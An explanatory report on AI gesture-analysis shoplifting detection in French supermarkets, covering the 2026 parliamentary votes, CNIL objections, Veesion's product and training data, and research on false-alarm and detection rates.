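# AI shoplifting detection in French supermarkets

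## What changed in French shops in February 2026?

AI shoplifting detection drew international attention in February 2026, when the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, voted to permit it as an experiment. The software picks out possible thefts in live footage from a shop's security cameras. The type that has spread in France, gesture-analysis software, looks for movements associated with theft, such as putting a product in a bag, and sends a short clip to staff. Thousands of French shops use it.

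Gwenaël Badets (2024) described one alert in *Dans ce supermarché, l’IA détecte les vols à l’étalage*, an article for the regional newspaper *Sud Ouest*. A camera in a Carrefour Market in Bordeaux filmed a customer sliding a cheese into her coat. The manager received a phone notification with a ten-second clip and a caption about a suspicious gesture close to the body, and the shop's security guard received the same clip. The customer had not yet stolen anything, because hiding goods in a bag or coat is not theft before the till. The guard's next step depends on whether the customer takes the cheese out and pays for it.

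Paul Midy, the deputy behind the bill that the Assembly passed, explained the appeal of such alerts to the law committee of the Assemblée nationale on 28 January 2026. He said most small shops already have cameras and a screen beside the till, but shopkeepers have other work to do and cannot keep watching it, so an alert prompts them to look. According to Midy, a person still makes the decision, and in most cases the shopkeeper simply makes sure that the customer pays. In Farrant's Euronews report, *French supermarkets are turning to AI to catch shoplifters*, Nelson Lopes, who manages a supermarket in Montreuil, just outside Paris, said that some alerts show an ambiguous gesture and that concealment has everyone watching the cameras.

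French shops were already using the technology before February 2026, though headlines like Farrant's can give the impression that it was new. When Badets visited the Bordeaux supermarket in July 2024, it had been running the system for four years, since about 2020. The legal argument was also well under way. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, published its position on such cameras in July 2022, and Midy, Bazin and colleagues (2025) put forward the bill *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants* on 18 March 2025, eleven months before the vote.

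The deputies knew that they were voting on an existing practice. Midy told the committee that 2,000 to 3,000 French shops used the technology even though the law did not fully authorise it. Hervé Saulignac, a Socialist member, then proposed renaming the bill, whose original title promised to improve the protection of shopkeepers through "digital tools". He wanted the title to refer to regulating shopkeepers' use of algorithmic video surveillance, since Midy had conceded that the bill aimed to create a legal framework for something shops already did. The committee rejected the amendment, but the title that the Assembly adopted on 16 February moved some way towards Saulignac's. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants d’outils d’analyse* (2026) refers to regulating shopkeepers' use of analysis tools, and it provides for an experiment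 that would run until the end of 2027.

Three days before that vote, SPAR International (2026) announced a partnership with Veesion, the Paris company that supplies the software in the Bordeaux shop. SPAR International supports the operators that run Spar shops under licence around the world. The agreement lets those operators use Veesion's product but does not require them to. The timing made it easy to connect the announcement with the vote, but the announcement contains no mention of France and is not evidence that French Spar shops have the software.

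In a second announcement, on 20 February, Carrefour and Vusion (2026) said that Carrefour would equip all its French hypermarkets and supermarkets by 2030 with electronic shelf labels, smart rails and AI-driven cameras from Vusion, which supplies digital equipment to shops. The two companies presented the cameras as a way to run shops more efficiently and improve customers' visits. This use is different from gesture analysis, and it does not mean that Carrefour as a group uses theft-detection software.

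### Veesion and the French market

Damien Menigaux, Benoit Koenig and Thibault David began the Veesion project as students on a joint artificial intelligence degree at HEC Paris, a business school, and the École polytechnique, an engineering school. Their entry for Microsoft's Imagine Cup, a student competition, already described gesture recognition as the way to catch shop theft in real time. They founded the company in 2018. Koenig was interested partly because his uncle runs three supermarkets in Paris, he told Business Insider in an interview quoted in NDTV's *This AI Tech Catches Shoplifters Before They Even Steal Anything* (2025).

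Development took two years, Koenig told Badets, and one of the first investors, a security specialist from Bordeaux, helped work out which gestures the software should look for. Koenig also said the founders wanted a product accessible to small independent shops and franchises as well as the big groups. Veesion's *Turn your existing cameras into an early-warning system* describes a design that suits this aim, in which a shop keeps its cameras and adds a server that does the detecting and a mobile application that receives the alerts.

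Nearly every figure on Veesion's growth comes from Veesion. On an undated recruitment page, the company reports more than 3,000 clients worldwide and $10 million raised from investors. By July 2024 it had 3,900 clients in 25 countries, a staff of 100, and 60 per cent of its revenue from outside France, according to Badets. In May 2025 it raised a further €38 million, about $43 million, to expand in the United States, according to The Next Web's *US shoplifting ‘epidemic’ sparks demand for French AI cameras* (2025). A month later NDTV reported that the software was in 5,000 shops across Europe, Canada and the United States. SAN's *Stores test AI-powered shoplifting prediction software* lists Ace Hardware, 7-Eleven and Grocery Outlet as American customers, based on Veesion's website. Some of these counts are of clients and others are of shops, and one client may own several shops, so they show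 growth but don't measure it exactly.

Farrant attributes 2,000 to 3,000 French shops to Veesion alone, but Midy gave the committee the same range for all French shops using this kind of software, whoever supplied it. Both can be right only if Veesion has almost the whole market, and they may be repeating the same company estimate but describing it differently. The range is at least plausible for Veesion. If France still accounted for 40 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025, as it did in 2024, and for the same share of its shops, about 2,000 of its 5,000 shops would be French, though no independent count confirms any of these figures.

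Nicolas Freby, who manages the Bordeaux supermarket, told Badets that he paid €250 a month for the software in 2024. Latifa Gharbi, a pharmacist in Paris, told Euronews that she pays €200 a month and does without a security guard. These are only two customers, but if their prices are typical, 2,000 to 3,000 French shops would together spend roughly €5 million to €9 million a year. A single shop would pay €2,400 to €3,000 a year, which largely explains why small shops have bought the software without waiting for the law.

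Most of the users who have spoken publicly run smaller businesses, and Koenig cited Freby's supermarket as an example. It carries the Carrefour Market name but is a franchise, so its use of the software is little evidence of Carrefour's own policy. The only other French shops that the press has linked to the software by name or place are Lopes's supermarket, Gharbi's pharmacy and a supermarket run by Arul Judson, who says his losses have fallen by about half.

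Veesion claims the largest customer base on the market. Its most likely French competitors are XXII, Wintics and Vizzia. Midy (2026), in *visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants grâce à l’usage d’outils numériques*, lists all four companies as suppliers of algorithmic video software that he met at a round table while preparing his report for the law committee. Such software is also used in streets and at public events, so attending the round table does not prove that a company sells to shops.

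Opponents wrote in an amendment filed with the Assemblée nationale that the bill originated in Veesion's lobbying. The hearings confirm that Veesion had access to the rapporteur, Midy, who also heard the CNIL, the interior ministry and the retail trade body Perifem. The hearings do not establish who first had the idea for the bill.

### Cameras, permits and missing goods

Gesture-analysis software analyses footage from ordinary shop cameras, which French law regulates. According to Midy's report, a law of January 1995 made it possible for a shop open to the public to install cameras if it is particularly exposed to assault or theft. The shop needs an authorisation from the prefect, the state's representative in each *département*, or in Paris from the prefect of police, after a departmental commission has given its opinion. The authorisation lasts five years, is renewable, and sets how long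 the shop may keep recordings, up to one month. Thousands of shops hold a valid authorisation for their cameras, but whether they may add software that analyses the images is disputed.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data. It sets the conditions under which an organisation may process information about identifiable people and gives those people rights, including in many cases a right to object. It applies to shop cameras with or without AI detection software. The CNIL enforces it in France and can order an organisation to stop a practice. According to Midy's report, the CNIL gave formal notice to six municipalities that were using software on street cameras to detect offences such as illegal parking.

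The name of the technology is disputed. The CNIL and Midy call the systems "augmented cameras", which the CNIL defines as cameras coupled with software that automatically extracts information from the footage. Critics prefer "algorithmic video surveillance", which covers any automatic analysis of surveillance footage, in streets as well as shops. When the Assemblée nationale (2026) debated the bill on 2 February, the deputy Élisa Martin objected that its explanatory text blandly described algorithmic video surveillance as the automatic analysis of images.

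Shops buy the software to reduce stock loss, which retailers call shrinkage. This means goods found missing at inventory because of customer theft, staff theft, error or damage. An inventory shows how much is missing but not why, so any figure for customer theft alone is partly an estimate. Koenig mentions employee theft as a second target for the software, and NDTV reports an estimate that such theft costs retailers as much as shoplifting does.

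The retail trade body Perifem (2023) estimated in its response to the CNIL's consultation on augmented cameras that theft from shops costs about €7 billion a year in lost sales. Midy told the committee that theft can take up to 4 per cent of a small shop's turnover, when the average margin is 2 per cent. Police record far fewer thefts than Perifem's estimate implies. Katiana Levavasseur, a deputy of the far-right National Rally, told the same committee that police and gendarmes recorded nearly 42,000 cases of shoplifting in 2022. Brigitte Liso, from Midy's group, gave the figure of 42,000 for 2024, so at least one of them may have had the wrong year.

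Dividing the trade's estimate of €7 billion by the 42,000 cases police recorded gives a loss of more than €160,000 per theft, which is implausible for goods like cheese and chocolate. Shopkeepers must leave the great majority of thefts unreported. The trade's estimate may also be too high, but the police figures don't show by how much. It is easier to establish that theft is common. According to Liso, 82 per cent of shopkeepers said they had been victims of it in 2024.

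### The dispute

Shopkeepers cannot watch for theft all day and want help, and those who have bought the software say that it pays for itself. The CNIL says that shops may not use it until a specific law allows it. Nacera Bekhat, who heads the CNIL's digital economy department, repeated this position in an October 2025 interview with Baqué (2025), *Walking through a store aisle does not mean I have consented*. She said that systems that analyse people's behaviour across a whole shop to detect theft cannot currently be used. Veesion, which makes the software, considers it lawful and has contested the need for a law for years. In its response to the CNIL's consultation, Veesion (2023) described the software as a decision aid with the same purpose as the cameras already in place, and stressed that it neither recognises faces nor follows individual customers. Veesion (2024) later argued to the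 European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, that the CNIL's demand for a specific law contradicts the spirit of the GDPR. No such law exists, and shops continue to use the software.

The February vote did not create a law, because a French bill normally needs the Senate's agreement as well. In July 2026 Midy's allies tried a shorter route by filing an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to add the shop experiment, with the same end date of 31 December 2027, to a government bill on public order known as RIPOST. Parliament removed the shop provision before the final vote on 21 July (Assemblée nationale, *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates*, 2026). By September 2026 no law permitted gesture-analysis software in French shops.

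## How does the software turn camera footage into an alert?

The software uses footage from the shop's own cameras, such as the roughly thirty in Freby's supermarket in Bordeaux. Veesion adds a server to them that is about the size of a computer, Miguel Inocentes, who sells the product in South Africa, told TechCentral in 2024.

Inocentes described the analysis as a deep-learning model with three layers. The first finds people in the image, the second finds products on a shelf, and the third looks for gestures and picks out suspicious ones. Engineers build a deep-learning model by running many examples through a large mathematical function and adjusting it until its outputs match the examples, rather than by writing a rule for each gesture.

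In the case of the customer in Bordeaux who slid a cheese into her coat, the first layer of the software marks the part of the image that contains her, and the second marks the products on the dairy shelf. The third has to analyse a series of images covering several seconds, because a single image of a hand at the opening of a coat doesn't show whether the hand is going in or coming out. The software gives the movement a score, and if the score passes a set threshold, it cuts out a clip and sends it to staff.

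According to Inocentes, the clip lasts 8 to 20 seconds and goes to the shop's group on the messaging app Telegram, though Veesion was building its own app. The clip has to show how the gesture began, so the server must always hold the last few seconds of footage. After an incident, the manager can enter the type and value of the goods, and the system compiles these into weekly, monthly and yearly accounts.

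Veesion has disclosed the hardware, the order of the three layers and the form of the alert. The score and the threshold are inferred from how such systems generally work. Veesion's *Our technology* sums up the process as analysing, detecting and alerting. It gives no details of the model, the number of images it analyses at a time or the score that triggers an alert.

Veesion's *What gestures are detected by an intelligent shoplifting prevention solution?* (2025) lists hiding products under clothing or in a personal bag as high priority. It also includes putting goods into a rucksack, a shopping bag, a pushchair or an unusual container such as a helmet. Customers can also trigger an alert by eating in the shop, opening packaging, removing a security tag, or picking up at least four loose items and adding them to a bag. One category covers products held close to the body when it is unclear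 whether the customer is hiding them, and another covers ambiguous gestures.

The alert in Bordeaux had a caption about a suspicious gesture close to the body, which matches one of these categories. Software that only measured how unusual a movement was could not produce such a caption. Veesion's model therefore probably sorts gestures into named classes, and someone must have labelled examples of each class for it.

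The software can't detect thefts that involve no telltale gesture. Freby told Badets about a man who printed €3 barcodes at home and stuck one on a €30 bottle each day, eleven times in all. Freby caught him because the inventory showed too few bottles of an expensive wine and too many of a cheap one.

### Two ways to analyse a movement

Researchers have two main ways of turning a few seconds of footage into a score. The more direct one is to feed the video itself into a neural network, which processes a block of consecutive images together so that it can use movement as well as shape. Developers usually train the network on clips that people have labelled, for example as theft or ordinary shopping, and it then gives each new clip a probability for each label. Because the network receives every pixel, it can use the product, the bag and the shelf as well as the hand, but it also receives the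 customer's face, skin colour and clothes.

Some direct methods need no examples of theft. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (2026) cites one that predicts the next image in a video and another that trains a network to put shuffled pieces of video back in order. Developers train such models on ordinary footage and treat large errors on new footage as a sign that something unusual is happening.

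The second approach first reduces each person to a stick figure, a step called pose estimation. Software finds the wrists, elbows, shoulders, hips and other joints in each image and records each position as two coordinates. The list of these positions over time is called a joint sequence. Systems commonly track 17 joints, so at ten images a second, four seconds of movement produce 40 × 17 × 2 = 1,360 numbers, compared with about 250 million for the same four seconds of high-definition colour video.

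A model can classify a sequence of joint positions in the same way as a video clip, or it can give the sequence an anomaly score, which rises as the movement departs from ordinary shopping. The software sends an alert when the score exceeds a threshold that people choose.

In this invented example, a model trained on ordinary shopping predicts the position of a customer's right wrist once a second for five seconds. Its anomaly score is the average distance, in pixels, between the predicted and actual positions. A customer picks up a cheese, and in the fourth second the model predicts that her wrist will be over her basket, at (245, 270). Her hand is actually in the bag on her shoulder, with her wrist at (209, 222). The differences are 36 and 48 pixels, so the distance for that second is √(36² + 48²) = 60 pixels. The table compares her with three other customers.

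| What the customer does | Distance in each second | Score | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a cheese in a basket | 5, 10, 12, 8, 5 | 8 | No alert | No alert |
| Puts a cheese in a shoulder bag | 5, 10, 40, 60, 25 | 28 | Alert | Alert |
| Puts a phone in a shoulder bag | 5, 8, 38, 57, 22 | 26 | Alert | No alert |
| Slips a cheese into a coat | 5, 10, 30, 45, 20 | 22 | Alert | No alert |

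With the threshold at 20, the software flags both hidden cheeses, but also the phone. Raising the threshold to 27 removes the false alarm, but the software then misses the cheese in the coat. No threshold sorts all four cases correctly, because the phone scores higher than the cheese in the coat. A better result requires information that joint positions do not include, such as what the customer is holding.

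Freby told Badets that at first his shop received an alert whenever a customer put a phone in a pocket, but he said the system now worked very well.

Anomaly scores appeal to researchers because footage of ordinary shopping is much easier to find than footage of real thefts. *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* (2025) introduced PoseLift, a dataset that its researchers built with a retail store. It contains anonymised body-joint data from real conditions instead of video, so other researchers can use it without seeing the customers. The researchers then ran existing anomaly detection models on it. The dataset is limited because it comes from a single shop, and another shop will have different shelves and camera angles.

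*Shopformer* (2025) presents a shoplifting detection model built on a transformer, a type of neural network that relates every element of a sequence to the others. The paper reports finding no earlier shoplifting model that worked on sequences of body-joint positions, so it compares Shopformer with four general models. One estimates how probable a movement is among ordinary movements and treats improbable ones as anomalies. It represents the body as a network of connected joints, so the elbow's position affects the calculation for the wrist. A second, TSGAD, combines two tests. It compresses each pose and tries to rebuild it, which works badly for unfamiliar poses, and it also predicts where the person will move next. A third, SPARTA, is also a transformer.

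As *Shopformer* points out, these general models look for any unusual behaviour. A customer who kneels to tie a shoelace or runs after a child may move more unusually than a practised thief. An anomaly score is therefore only indirect evidence of theft, and a system that relies on it also needs either a step that recognises concealment or a person who checks the clip.

Ordinary behaviour also changes, for example when customers wear coats in winter or shops move their shelves. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation* addresses this by updating a pose-based model periodically, whereas earlier work trained it only once.

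Veesion's public descriptions do not make clear which approach it uses. Koenig told Business Insider, as quoted by SAN, that the algorithm tracks only how body parts move over time, which sounds like pose estimation. But a model given only joint positions could not tell a rucksack from a pushchair, and Veesion lists them separately. The company must therefore either analyse the video directly or combine joint positions with object recognition.

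### Where the training examples come from

Sean Ward, a senior account executive at Veesion, told the news site Silicon Republic in December 2022 that the company had trained its model on thousands of hours of footage. Some came from publicly available videos, and the rest was the company's own, which it could adapt to the gestures it wanted the model to recognise. According to SAN, Veesion said the footage captured shoplifters in action. Neither account gives the proportion of real to acted thefts.

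The proportion matters because acted thefts differ from real ones. An actor tends to perform the gesture clearly and in view of the camera, while a thief tries to make it look ordinary or hides it behind a trolley or their own back. Ordinary customers also do things that a script is likely to leave out, such as putting a product in a bag and taking it out again to look for a cheaper one. A model that can tell acted theft from acted shopping may therefore be relying on features of the acting that are absent from real thefts. Public datasets only partly solve this problem. UCF-Crime, which researchers often use, contains real footage, but *Shopformer* notes that it was not designed for shoplifting and lacks detailed labels of behaviour.

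*The problem with annotation. Human labour and outsourcing between France and Madagascar* (2023) gives the fullest account of how people label such footage. It describes a French start-up, launched in 2018, whose product detects shoplifting through a shop's existing cameras. The researchers changed the names of all the companies and call this one AIView. They did their interviews in 2021 and early 2022.

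AIView's technicians began by visiting a shop and searching its recordings for thefts. They labelled clear cases "theft" and doubtful ones "suspicious". Workers in Madagascar then took a course with examples of normal and suspicious gestures, labelled clips of six to eight seconds, and checked each other's labels. When they noticed customers hiding products in their clothes and had no label for it, they told AIView, which added one. A rectangular object going into a pocket could be a bar of chocolate or the customer's own phone, and the annotators discussed doubtful cases with the company over a chat service.

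Shop staff could also confirm a theft or report a problem with the detection. One supermarket manager asked AIView to stop sending alerts about shopping bags because there were too many. Each shop therefore partly decides what counts as suspicious. Ward described Veesion's product in a similar way, saying that its main model contains a fixed set of gestures and the software then adapts to each shop's policies.

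Veesion reuses material from its customers' shops in some form. Ward said the product improves through "active learning" from stored data in the shops where it operates. This term usually means that developers select the examples that are hardest for a model and ask people to label them. He added that each shop's data stays separate, partly because of the GDPR and partly because the company had no room to keep so much video. In its 2025 list of gestures, Veesion wrote that the system learns from previous alerts, which are clips of customers. It is unclear whether those clips leave the shop, or whether one shop's clips help train the model that other shops use.

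*Our technology* describes this improvement as autonomous, which is hard to take literally because a guard, a shopkeeper or an annotator has to judge whether an alert was right. Staff who mark false alarms can help the software send fewer of them, but a theft that triggered no alert leaves no clip to learn from. To find missed thefts, someone has to go through ordinary recordings, as AIView's technicians did.

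### Does the software analyse only gestures?

Veesion's main response to concerns about privacy and discrimination is that its software analyses only gestures. The company made this argument in its note for the CNIL's consultation (Veesion, 2022). In an interview with the investment firm Verve Ventures, it went further and described a gesture detection system that has no memory and ignores a person's appearance.

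It is credible that the software works without facial recognition. Detecting a hand going into a bag does not require a name or a match with a stored face, and none of the evidence about the product suggests that it uses either. Its data could still be biometric in the legal sense.

The word "only" is harder to defend, because by Veesion's own account the software also detects people and products, and its categories include rucksacks, pushchairs and helmets. The same arm movement can therefore lead to a different alert, or to none, depending on what the customer has brought into the shop. The claim that the software has no memory also needs qualifying. The software has to connect images of a person over several seconds to establish that they have picked up four items and put them in a bag, so it cannot treat each image separately. The claim makes sense if it means that the software does not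 recognise people from one visit to the next.

Appearance may also affect the result unintentionally. A network that analyses video directly receives the whole picture, so if the thieves in its training clips wore hooded tops more often than other shoppers, a hooded top can raise the score. Pose estimation removes most of this information, although the joints still reflect a person's height, build and way of walking. Koenig says Veesion's algorithm takes no account of looks, but confirming this would require a test in which people with different bodies and clothes perform the same gestures in front of the cameras.

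The staff see the customer as well as the gesture. The clip that Freby received in Bordeaux was ordinary video of a woman in a shop, and he and his guard could see what she looked like before deciding what to do. The annotators in Madagascar also saw what customers looked like. One told the researchers that the clips showed families, couples and old people, sometimes breaking products.

### How automated is it?

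In a July 2024 post whose title translates as "real illegality, fake algorithms", the French digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net questioned whether Veesion's product was as automated as its marketing suggested. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the association's review of the RIPOST law, still links to that post but describes the product as software that analyses movements.

The best evidence for such doubts comes from the study of AIView. AIView's annotators worked in shifts that covered nights and weekends, and they had less than a minute to identify a theft. One said that if a child broke a bottle, the annotator labelled the clip as suspicious and the supermarket's employees then received an alert. The researchers concluded that the annotators were watching a nearly live stream and acting as remote security guards. They suspected that the algorithm only detected human figures and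 that people did the rest. They call this "AI impersonation", in which workers do a task that customers believe a machine is doing.

AIView may well be Veesion. Both are French, date from 2018 and sell software that uses existing cameras to detect gestures associated with theft. Their sizes match less well, since AIView reported just over 100 shops and Veesion claimed more than 2,000 by December 2022, though the figures may come from different dates. In Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025), a journalist describes meeting Malagasy annotators who had worked on Veesion's software, after identifying them through the company's website. This confirms that people in Madagascar worked on the product, but not that they watched customers live, because labelling stored clips is a normal part of building any such system.

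The researchers' suspicion that the algorithm only detected human figures is also doubtful because of the number of annotators it would have required. AIView reported almost 5,000 cameras. Watching them all would have taken about 500 people at a time, even if each person could watch ten cameras at once. AIView used four annotation companies, and the one that the researchers studied had about 100 employees, who worked mainly for two French clients. Discarding images without people would not have reduced the work much in a busy supermarket. Unless the annotators saw only a small sample of the footage, the software must have selected clips using more than the presence of a person.

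Having people check clips the software has already selected would be far easier. In December 2022 Veesion reported more than 100,000 suspicious gestures a month. Watching 100,000 eight-second clips takes about 220 hours, little more than one full-time job, although a company would need several people to cover all opening hours. The labour would also be cheap. The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech’s AI ambitions* reports that most data workers there earned between 96 and 126 euros a month. A product in which remote workers check clips selected by software would fit both the annotators' accounts and Veesion's claim to have a working gesture model.

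*Who makes the images legible?* (Le Ludec et al., 2025), a later study of AIView and a system for public spaces, found that automatic surveillance always relies on people, both the annotators who prepare the data and the operators who interpret the results. On this view, human involvement is not a sign of fraud. It still matters a great deal to customers, though, whether a worker abroad labels old clips or watches customers while they shop.

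Veesion's closest answer is its general product description, *Our technology*, which attributes both the detection and the improvement to the system and does not mention annotators. The interviews about AIView are almost five years old, and video models have improved a great deal since, so a company that relied on live annotators in 2021 may no longer need them. Records of who opened a shop's video stream between a gesture and its alert would show whether annotators are involved. The CNIL has investigated Veesion, and the journalist who met the annotators obtained the CNIL's reports through a request for administrative documents.

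## How often does it flag innocent shoppers?

Nobody appears to have independently measured how often gesture-analysis software flags innocent customers in French shops. Veesion has given one figure for its own product, researchers have tested other models on real and acted thefts, and a French committee evaluated related software used around the 2024 Olympic Games. These sources use different measures of error.

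The detection rate is the share of thieves the software flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent customers it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real thefts. A manager notices precision because it determines how many of the alerts waste staff time. An innocent customer has more reason to care about the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that an ordinary visit triggers an alert.

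Precision can be low even when the false-alarm rate is low, because few customers steal. In an invented example, 1,000 people visit a shop and 10 of them steal. The software catches 80% of the thieves, or 8 people. Its false-alarm rate is 2%, so it also flags about 20 of the 990 innocent visitors. Only 8 of the 28 alerts are correct, a precision of about 29%.

Precision is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of visitors who steal, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In the table, *d* stays at 80% while *p* and *f* vary.

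| Thieves per 1,000 visitors | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.6 | 20 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.6 | 2 | 44% |

The same software would therefore look much worse in a shop with little theft. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, an honest customer who shops twice a week would trigger about two alerts a year. At 0.2%, the same customer would trigger about one every five years. Raising the alert threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but the software then misses more thefts, so high precision alone does not make a product good.

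### What Veesion has disclosed

Koenig told Business Insider that businesses using Veesion's software had considered more than 85% of its alerts relevant, SAN reported. A relevant alert doesn't necessarily involve theft. Veesion's list of gestures includes eating in the shop and ambiguous movements, and a manager may reasonably call an alert relevant when a customer puts a cheese in her own bag and then pays for it. The share of alerts that concern real thefts could therefore be well below 85%. If remote workers screen some clips before staff receive them, the figure also partly reflects their screening.

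Suppose the 85% figure is the precision. If 10 in every 1,000 visitors are thieves and the system detects 80% of them, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.14%, which is very low.

Such a rate is possible if the software sends few alerts, and it appears to, judging by Veesion's own numbers. In December 2022, the company reported 100,000 suspicious gestures a month from more than 2,000 shops, or roughly 50 per shop. Assuming a shop has 500 visits a day, or 15,000 a month, about one visit in 300 would trigger an alert. Even if every alert were wrong, the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.3%. But if 1% of visits involved theft, the shop would have 150 thefts a month and 50 alerts could cover at most a third of them, so either theft is rarer than that or the software misses most of it.

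Veesion also claims that security guards detect only 5% of thefts and that AI detects "up to 10 times more suspicious gestures". If every one of those gestures were a theft, the AI would detect at most 50% of thefts. Many of the gestures will not be thefts, and software can flag more of them by sending more false alarms.

Opponents of the Midy bill proposed to ban automatic analysis of shop footage and to require a CNIL audit of the software behind any shop's cameras (Martin, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026, *Amendement n° 2*), but the Assembly rejected the amendment. Its explanatory text calls the algorithms unreliable because they pick out ordinary behaviour such as sitting, standing or running. That criticism applies better to street surveillance than to Veesion's product, which mostly looks for concealment. The text's other objection, that the algorithms are "black boxes" under the companies'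 control, is stronger, because shopkeepers have only the seller's figures. However, an auditor could measure errors without the code by watching a sample of a shop's complete footage and comparing it with the alerts.

### Results from research

Researchers at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte have tested models on real thefts from an American shop. Their main measure, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a model scores a random image from a theft as more anomalous than a random image of ordinary shopping. Guessing would score 50%, and a perfect model would score 100%.

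The January 2025 test in *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* used 43 real thefts from the PoseLift dataset. The best of three models scored 67%. When the researchers set its threshold to make the two error rates equal, it missed 39% of the theft images and flagged 39% of the normal ones. The other two models came within two percentage points of that. If these rates applied to whole visits, the software would catch 6 of the 10 thieves in the invented example and flag 386 innocent people, a precision below 2%. No shop would choose that setting, and errors on single images do not translate directly into errors about people, but the result is still far from a usable product. In one false alarm the paper describes, a customer walked past a shelf, looked at it, and later took a phone out of a pocket.

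The same group published a larger test in March 2026, *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*. Its dataset, RetailS, contains nearly 20 million images of ordinary shopping from six cameras over ten days. Researchers acted out 898 thefts in front of 15 different shelves, and the shop's security team supplied 53 real ones from two years of recordings. The best model scored 87% on the acted thefts but only 63% on the real ones, and a second fell from 75% to 58%. The third scored higher on the real thefts, at 62%, but its 52% on the acted ones was little better than guessing.

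Both sets of thefts came from one shop, so moving to a new shop can't explain the fall. The paper attributes it to differences in cameras, layout and shoppers' behaviour. Real thefts clustered around three of the cameras, whereas the researchers had spread their acted thefts across all six. Camera position affected the best model's score on acted thefts, which ranged from 71% to 83% when the researchers trained and tested it on one camera at a time. Scores differed by less than two points between goods hidden in bags, hoodies, jackets and trousers. The acted gestures may also have been clearer than real ones.

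More footage of ordinary shopping helped very little. RetailS has almost 400 times as many training images as PoseLift, yet training on it raised the best model's score on real thefts only from 61% to 63%. Veesion writes that its product becomes more reliable as it collects more data. That may be true of clips that staff have labelled, but the American results give no reason to expect much improvement from more footage alone.

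Regular updates helped more consistently. Models retrained every half-day or day beat the fixed versions in 91.6% of comparisons. Also recalculating the threshold after each update raised scores by another 1 to 2%, but the false-alarm rate varied considerably from one period to the next. A customer's chance of triggering an alert could therefore change from day to day even if they behaved the same way.

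A different approach had far better precision, though only on staged clips. Yagersew (2026), in *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models*, tested part of Paza, a system meant as a cheaper alternative to Veesion. It uses a general AI model, Qwen3.6-Plus, which can answer questions about images and has no special training on theft. Given five still images from each of 169 clips, the model flagged 51 of the 86 thefts (59%) and 6 of the 83 normal clips (7%), for a precision of 89.5%.

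The system achieved its high precision in a test where half of the customers were thieves. With 10 thieves among 1,000 visitors, the same error rates would give about 6 correct alerts and 72 false ones, and precision would fall to 8%. Staff could not then trust the alerts, as Yagersew argues they can. The risk to an innocent customer could also grow over a whole visit, because Paza can send images of anyone who stays in view near a product for three seconds to the model, and can send them again after ten seconds. If the model checked an innocent customer five times and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 31%.

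The low detection rate may be partly an effect of the test. Five still images can miss the moment when a hand goes into a pocket. Yagersew expects live use to catch more thefts because the system would choose images around a suspicious movement, which is plausible, but the test did not cover it. Operators can also replace the model with a newer one, so these figures describe one model in spring 2026 rather than the best the method can do.

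Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers use the same footage. *Using Social Signals to Predict Shoplifting* (2021) points out that researchers who use the shoplifting clips in UCF-Crime have no agreed set of normal videos to compare them with. UCF-Crime has more than 1,000 normal videos, some of which were not filmed in shops. A model tested on those could score well partly by recognising whether a video was filmed in a shop.

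The two Charlotte papers show a similar problem. On a second measure, which averages precision over all thresholds, the best model scored 84% in the first paper. In the second paper, it scored 34% after training on the same PoseLift data, although the test included only ten more real thefts, 53 instead of 43. That addition is unlikely to explain so large a drop, so the papers may use different methods to calculate the measure.

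### The Olympic experiment

The official French field test closest to shoplifting detection looked for dangers to public safety, not theft. A law passed for the 2024 Games allowed software to search live footage for eight types of event. Wintics supplied the software to the Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP, and Videtics supplied it to the city of Cannes. The Comité d'évaluation, which the law created to assess the trial, reported the results in January 2025 in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*.

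The percentages below are the share of alerts that were false. They don't measure the share of innocent people who were flagged, because nobody counted all the innocent people who passed the cameras. The RATP figures cover the Olympics, the SNCF figures cover its whole trial, and the police figures cover the Paralympics.

| Event | False alerts | Committee's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden zone | RATP 324 of 1,546 (21%); SNCF 233 of 893 (26%) | Broadly satisfactory |
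| Overcrowding | RATP 41 of 346 (12%); police 42 of 401 (10%) | Broadly satisfactory |
| Moving in the wrong direction | Police 0 of 21 | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | Police 0 of 2 | Uncertain, with very few alerts |
| Abandoned object | RATP 151 of 193 (78%); SNCF 423 of 629 (67%) | Uneven |
| Weapon | Cannes only; many false alerts but no full count | Uneven, better in later trials |
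| Fire | Police 3 of 7 | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Police dropped it after early trials | Very unsatisfactory |

The software did best at detecting events defined by a person's position or direction, and did badly when it had to interpret the scene. For example, a suitcase is abandoned only if its owner has left, and the owner may be standing just outside the picture. Shoplifting is similarly hard to detect, because a product in a bag is stolen only if the customer fails to pay.

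Some operators also chose settings that kept alerts rare. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no alerts for them during the Olympics. Few false alarms are then weak evidence of the software's quality.

The Comité d'évaluation separated technical errors from alerts that were correct but useless. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 168 were false. Another 81 concerned cleaning equipment that was unattended but posed no danger. The remaining 21, or 8%, were relevant. RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts of all types and passed 14 of them to its security control room. Veesion's figure of 85%, by contrast, may count an alert as relevant even if the customer went on to pay.

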